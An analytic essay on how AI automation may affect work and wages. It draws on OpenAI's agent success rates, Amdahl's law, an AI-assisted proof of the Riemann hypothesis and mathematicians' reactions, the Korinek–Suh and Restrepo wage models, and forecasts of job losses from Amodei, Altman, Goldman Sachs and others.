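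The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI's staff still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to release a system.

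Speaking about computers, Huang explained to Fridman why speeding up only part of a job limits the overall gain. If calculation is half of a problem, doing it a million times faster only doubles the overall speed. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Similarly, if agents instantly did 46 percent of a researcher's work, the other 54 percent would take as long as before, so the researcher would get about 1.9 times as much done. At 90 percent the gain would be tenfold, and at 99 percent a hundredfold. An employer might pay very high wages to the people who do the last 1 percent, but only until AI can do that too.

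Asked a hypothetical question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents. But the median researcher's use of them in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few employers would pay that much to replace an office worker, but most office work needs far less computing than AI research does.

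### What is left for mathematicians

Mathematicians have seen more than OpenAI's researchers of what happens when AI can do the hardest part of a job. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks of work (DeepTech, *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研*, 2026). The problem had been open for 167 years. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would solve it together around 2050.

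In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had already drawn a distinction much like Huang's. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In Huang's terms, solving problems is the task and understanding is the purpose.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a task can be finished before its purpose is achieved. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean confirms that the logic is correct, but when the proof came out, mathematicians didn't yet understand how it works. Reading it at one line a second would take more than two years of full-time work.

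Explaining such proofs could keep many mathematicians busy, especially since OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems in October. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects something like this. He argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Some proofs by people already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb, and it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces.

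However, AI may soon be able to explain proofs as well as find them. If the purpose is for people to understand mathematics, AI can't understand it for them, but it could teach them. People would then still learn mathematics, perhaps more than they do now, but universities wouldn't need to employ as many mathematicians.

The medalists also warn that handing the task to AI can damage the purpose, a possibility Huang's distinction leaves out. Students learn to understand mathematics by working on problems, and advisers often choose a problem for what a student will learn from solving it. If an AI solves it first, the student saves time but loses the training. Huang's example of his own typing doesn't have this drawback, because people don't learn to run a company by typing.

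*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) at nearly 60 institutions. Of the respondents, 69.9 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. In the same survey, 76.3 percent expected more difficulty getting an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).

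The survey spread through department email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say the survey isn't a rigorous study. It also records expectations rather than job losses. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and everyone answered before the Riemann proof, so opinions may have become gloomier since.

Respondents disagreed about what universities will do. One found it equally plausible that AI would increase the demand for mathematicians, because "there need to be more of us to keep up with AI". Another imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 worth of AI for a professor and $40,000 a year for a postdoc, and didn't trust the administrator to choose well. The administrator might choose AI simply because it produces theorems for less money, without believing that it understands mathematics.

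Some mathematicians may leave even if there are jobs for them. DeepTech reports that more than three-quarters of the mathematicians surveyed felt less motivated to do research, and that over half of those who use AI in their research don't enjoy using it. They were discouraged by what AI had already done, whereas Huang blames the shortage of radiologists on people who exaggerated what AI would do.

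Mathematics is also unusually easy for AI to master because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which it can't do for a legal strategy or a nursing plan. Other professions may therefore have more time, but mathematicians' experience weakens the idea that work is safe because it is intellectually difficult.

### What happens to wages near full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to pay as AI takes over the last tasks. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, work is divided into very small tasks, and AI first takes over the ones that need the least computing. The tasks complement one another, so producing more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

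The table applies their basic equations to a simple example. One machine does as much as one worker in any task it can do, and workers can do every task. The wage starts at 1, the amount each worker produces before any automation. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is set at 0.5, so they are poor substitutes for one another.

| Tasks that machines can do | Wage with 3 machines per worker | Wage with 9 machines per worker |
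|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation raises wages at first, as Huang would expect. Machines increase the output of automated tasks, which makes the remaining work more valuable. But as that work shrinks, too many people compete for it. Some have to take tasks that machines can also do, and no employer will pay them more than a machine costs. Since any worker can do any task, everyone's wage then falls to that level. With nine machines per worker, this happens while a tenth of all tasks still needs people.

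Building more machines can delay the fall in wages. At 75 percent automation, tripling the number of machines raises the wage from 1 to 4, so in this model the investment boom that Huang celebrates is good for workers. At 100 percent automation, adding machines no longer raises the wage. With nine machines per worker, the economy then produces 10 per worker, but each worker earns only 1 of that by working.

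Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. Wages can rise forever if enough difficult tasks always remain, but they collapse if AI can eventually do every task. In their simulations of full automation within 20 years and within five, wages collapsed while the economy grew about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario.

Another of their scenarios looks more like the present, when software is far ahead of robots. In it, AI automates office work quickly, but a long list of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse at first and recover once investment catches up. The basic model treats workers as interchangeable, so it leaves out the years an accountant might need to retrain as an electrician.

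Everyone in the model has work even when wages collapse, so Huang could be right that jobs survive. The country would be rich enough to support everyone, but most of the income would go to the owners of machines unless workers owned shares in the machines or the government redistributed the income.

### Would anyone still need people?

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task-based model with Acemoglu, argues in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) that growth will eventually stop depending on people. He calls a task a bottleneck if, without more of it, either growth eventually stops or the value of a little more of it rises without limit. Once AI does all the bottleneck tasks, output grows in line with computing power. People may keep some other work, but wages approach the cost of the computing needed to replace workers, and workers' share of national income shrinks toward zero.

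A common reply is based on comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, computing power is limited, so companies should save it for its most valuable uses and hire people for the rest. Suppose an hour on a group of computers is worth $100 in drug research, and those computers could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in 15 minutes. Using them for that work would give up $25 of research, so a company should be willing to pay a bookkeeper up to $25 an hour. If better software cuts the time to one minute, the limit falls to $1.67 an hour.

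Comparative advantage therefore ensures that people have something useful to do, but not that it pays enough to live on. The bookkeeper's pay will fall unless computing becomes more valuable in other uses as fast as AI becomes more efficient at bookkeeping. Huang told No Priors he wouldn't be surprised if the cost of generating a token fell by a factor of a billion in ten years. If that happened, companies would have to find a very large number of new uses for AI to keep computing scarce.

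Physical work could keep people employed for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that people can keep some work if computing power has a limit and automating that work takes enough of it. If computing power grows without limit, people keep work only if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can never do. Robots can't bathe a frail person today, but that is weak evidence that they never will.

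*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that the economy will still need people to decide what AI should do, check its work and take legal responsibility for it. Otherwise, companies will accumulate AI output that looks valuable but does hidden damage. The danger is real, but companies may not hire people to prevent it. At the software company that doubled its output per developer, AI reviewed a growing share of code changes and people reviewed a shrinking share. The need for people to take legal responsibility might last longer, since a law can require a human signature however good AI becomes, but one person can sign off on a lot of work.

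The best reason to expect well-paid work after full automation is that customers may want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when AI could technically do everything. Huang's idea of purpose is most useful here, because if diners want a person to look after them, AI can't serve that purpose, however capable it is.

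Suppose workers earn 60 percent of a national income of 100. AI raises that income to 500, and people spend a fifth of it on services they want from a human. Workers then earn 100, two-thirds more than before, although their share has fallen to 20 percent. If people spend only 5 percent on such services, workers earn 25, less than half of what they used to. Workers' earnings would depend largely on how much the owners of the machines want services from humans.

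### Forecasts of capability

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI to reach this point very soon. Its best argument is that AI is already speeding up AI research, so better models help produce even better ones.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But Amdahl's law applies to AI research too. Until agents can also choose good research questions and run large experiments without help, the people who do this work will limit how fast the research can go.

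Korinek and Suh report that Geoffrey Hinton estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. His earlier forecast about radiologists is a reason to take the later dates seriously, since AI still does only a small part of their work ten years later.

Evidence from mathematics points the other way. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came earlier than even the field's most optimistic predictions, according to DeepTech. Tao, who was among the people best placed to predict it, was off by more than 20 years.

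### Forecasts of job losses

In May 2025, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The best argument for his warning is that AI is good at the work companies give to beginners, and companies can stop hiring them without announcing layoffs. He could still be right, since the five years run until May 2030, but unemployment is 4.0 percent and would have to more than double to reach 10 percent.

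Amodei now sounds more like Huang. Lichtenberg reports him saying that when AI takes over 90 percent of a job, everyone does the remaining 10 percent. If everyone spends the whole day on that 10 percent, the company produces ten times as much, so everyone keeps a job only if customers want ten times as much. Demand could plausibly grow that much for software, but not for tax returns. The argument also doesn't cover what people do after AI takes over the last 10 percent.

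Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also changed his tone. He once said that even chief executives could lose their jobs to AI, but in May 2026 he said that its rapid development wouldn't cause a global "jobs apocalypse", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The lack of mass layoffs so far is a good reason to expect fewer job losses in the near term, but a much weaker reason to change one's mind about AI that doesn't exist yet. Both men also sell AI to employers and the public, and have as much reason as Huang to sound reassuring.

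Unlike most optimists about jobs, Huang also expects AGI within a few years. His best argument is that companies have long lists of things they would do if they could, and that even very capable AI is useless to a company until people explain what the company wants and connect the AI to its systems. That could support years of hiring. To extend the forecast beyond those years, he would have to explain why AI won't learn to do that work too.

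Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs expects up to 9 percent of American workers, or about 15 million people, to lose their jobs to AI over a decade. Spread evenly, those losses would add 125,000 a month, or about 8 percent, to the 1.6 million layoffs in September, and the job market could probably cope. But Briggs finds that automation does little damage in good times and much more in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during four downturns since 1980 and didn't recover. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs during a two-year recession, they would add about 20 percent to monthly layoffs when few employers were hiring.

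Goldman expects AI to displace more workers after 2027. A historical pattern supports its forecast, but that pattern comes from machines that could do only routine work. If AI can do nearly everything people do, the 9 percent forecast could be far too low.

Other forecasters expect employers to be slow to cut staff. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich whose bun grows as the meat shrinks, because people do more checking and supervising as the core of the job gets smaller. The political writer Richard Hanania lists eight reasons why managers might keep staff they no longer need, including "To have people to boss around." That is probably true of many large organizations, but it is less reassuring for workers in a competitive industry, where a new company without the extra staff can charge lower prices.

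In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, labor economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment. He expects decades of change, with sudden and often unpleasant shifts in particular occupations. He asks people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment what the economy would do with all the extra output.

His question points to a gap in many gloomy forecasts, since companies won't keep producing things that nobody buys. But the buyers don't have to be workers. The owners of AI could spend the extra income on more data centers, as the largest technology companies already do. That spending now pays electricians and plumbers, but if robots learn to do their work, it could keep growing without employing many people.
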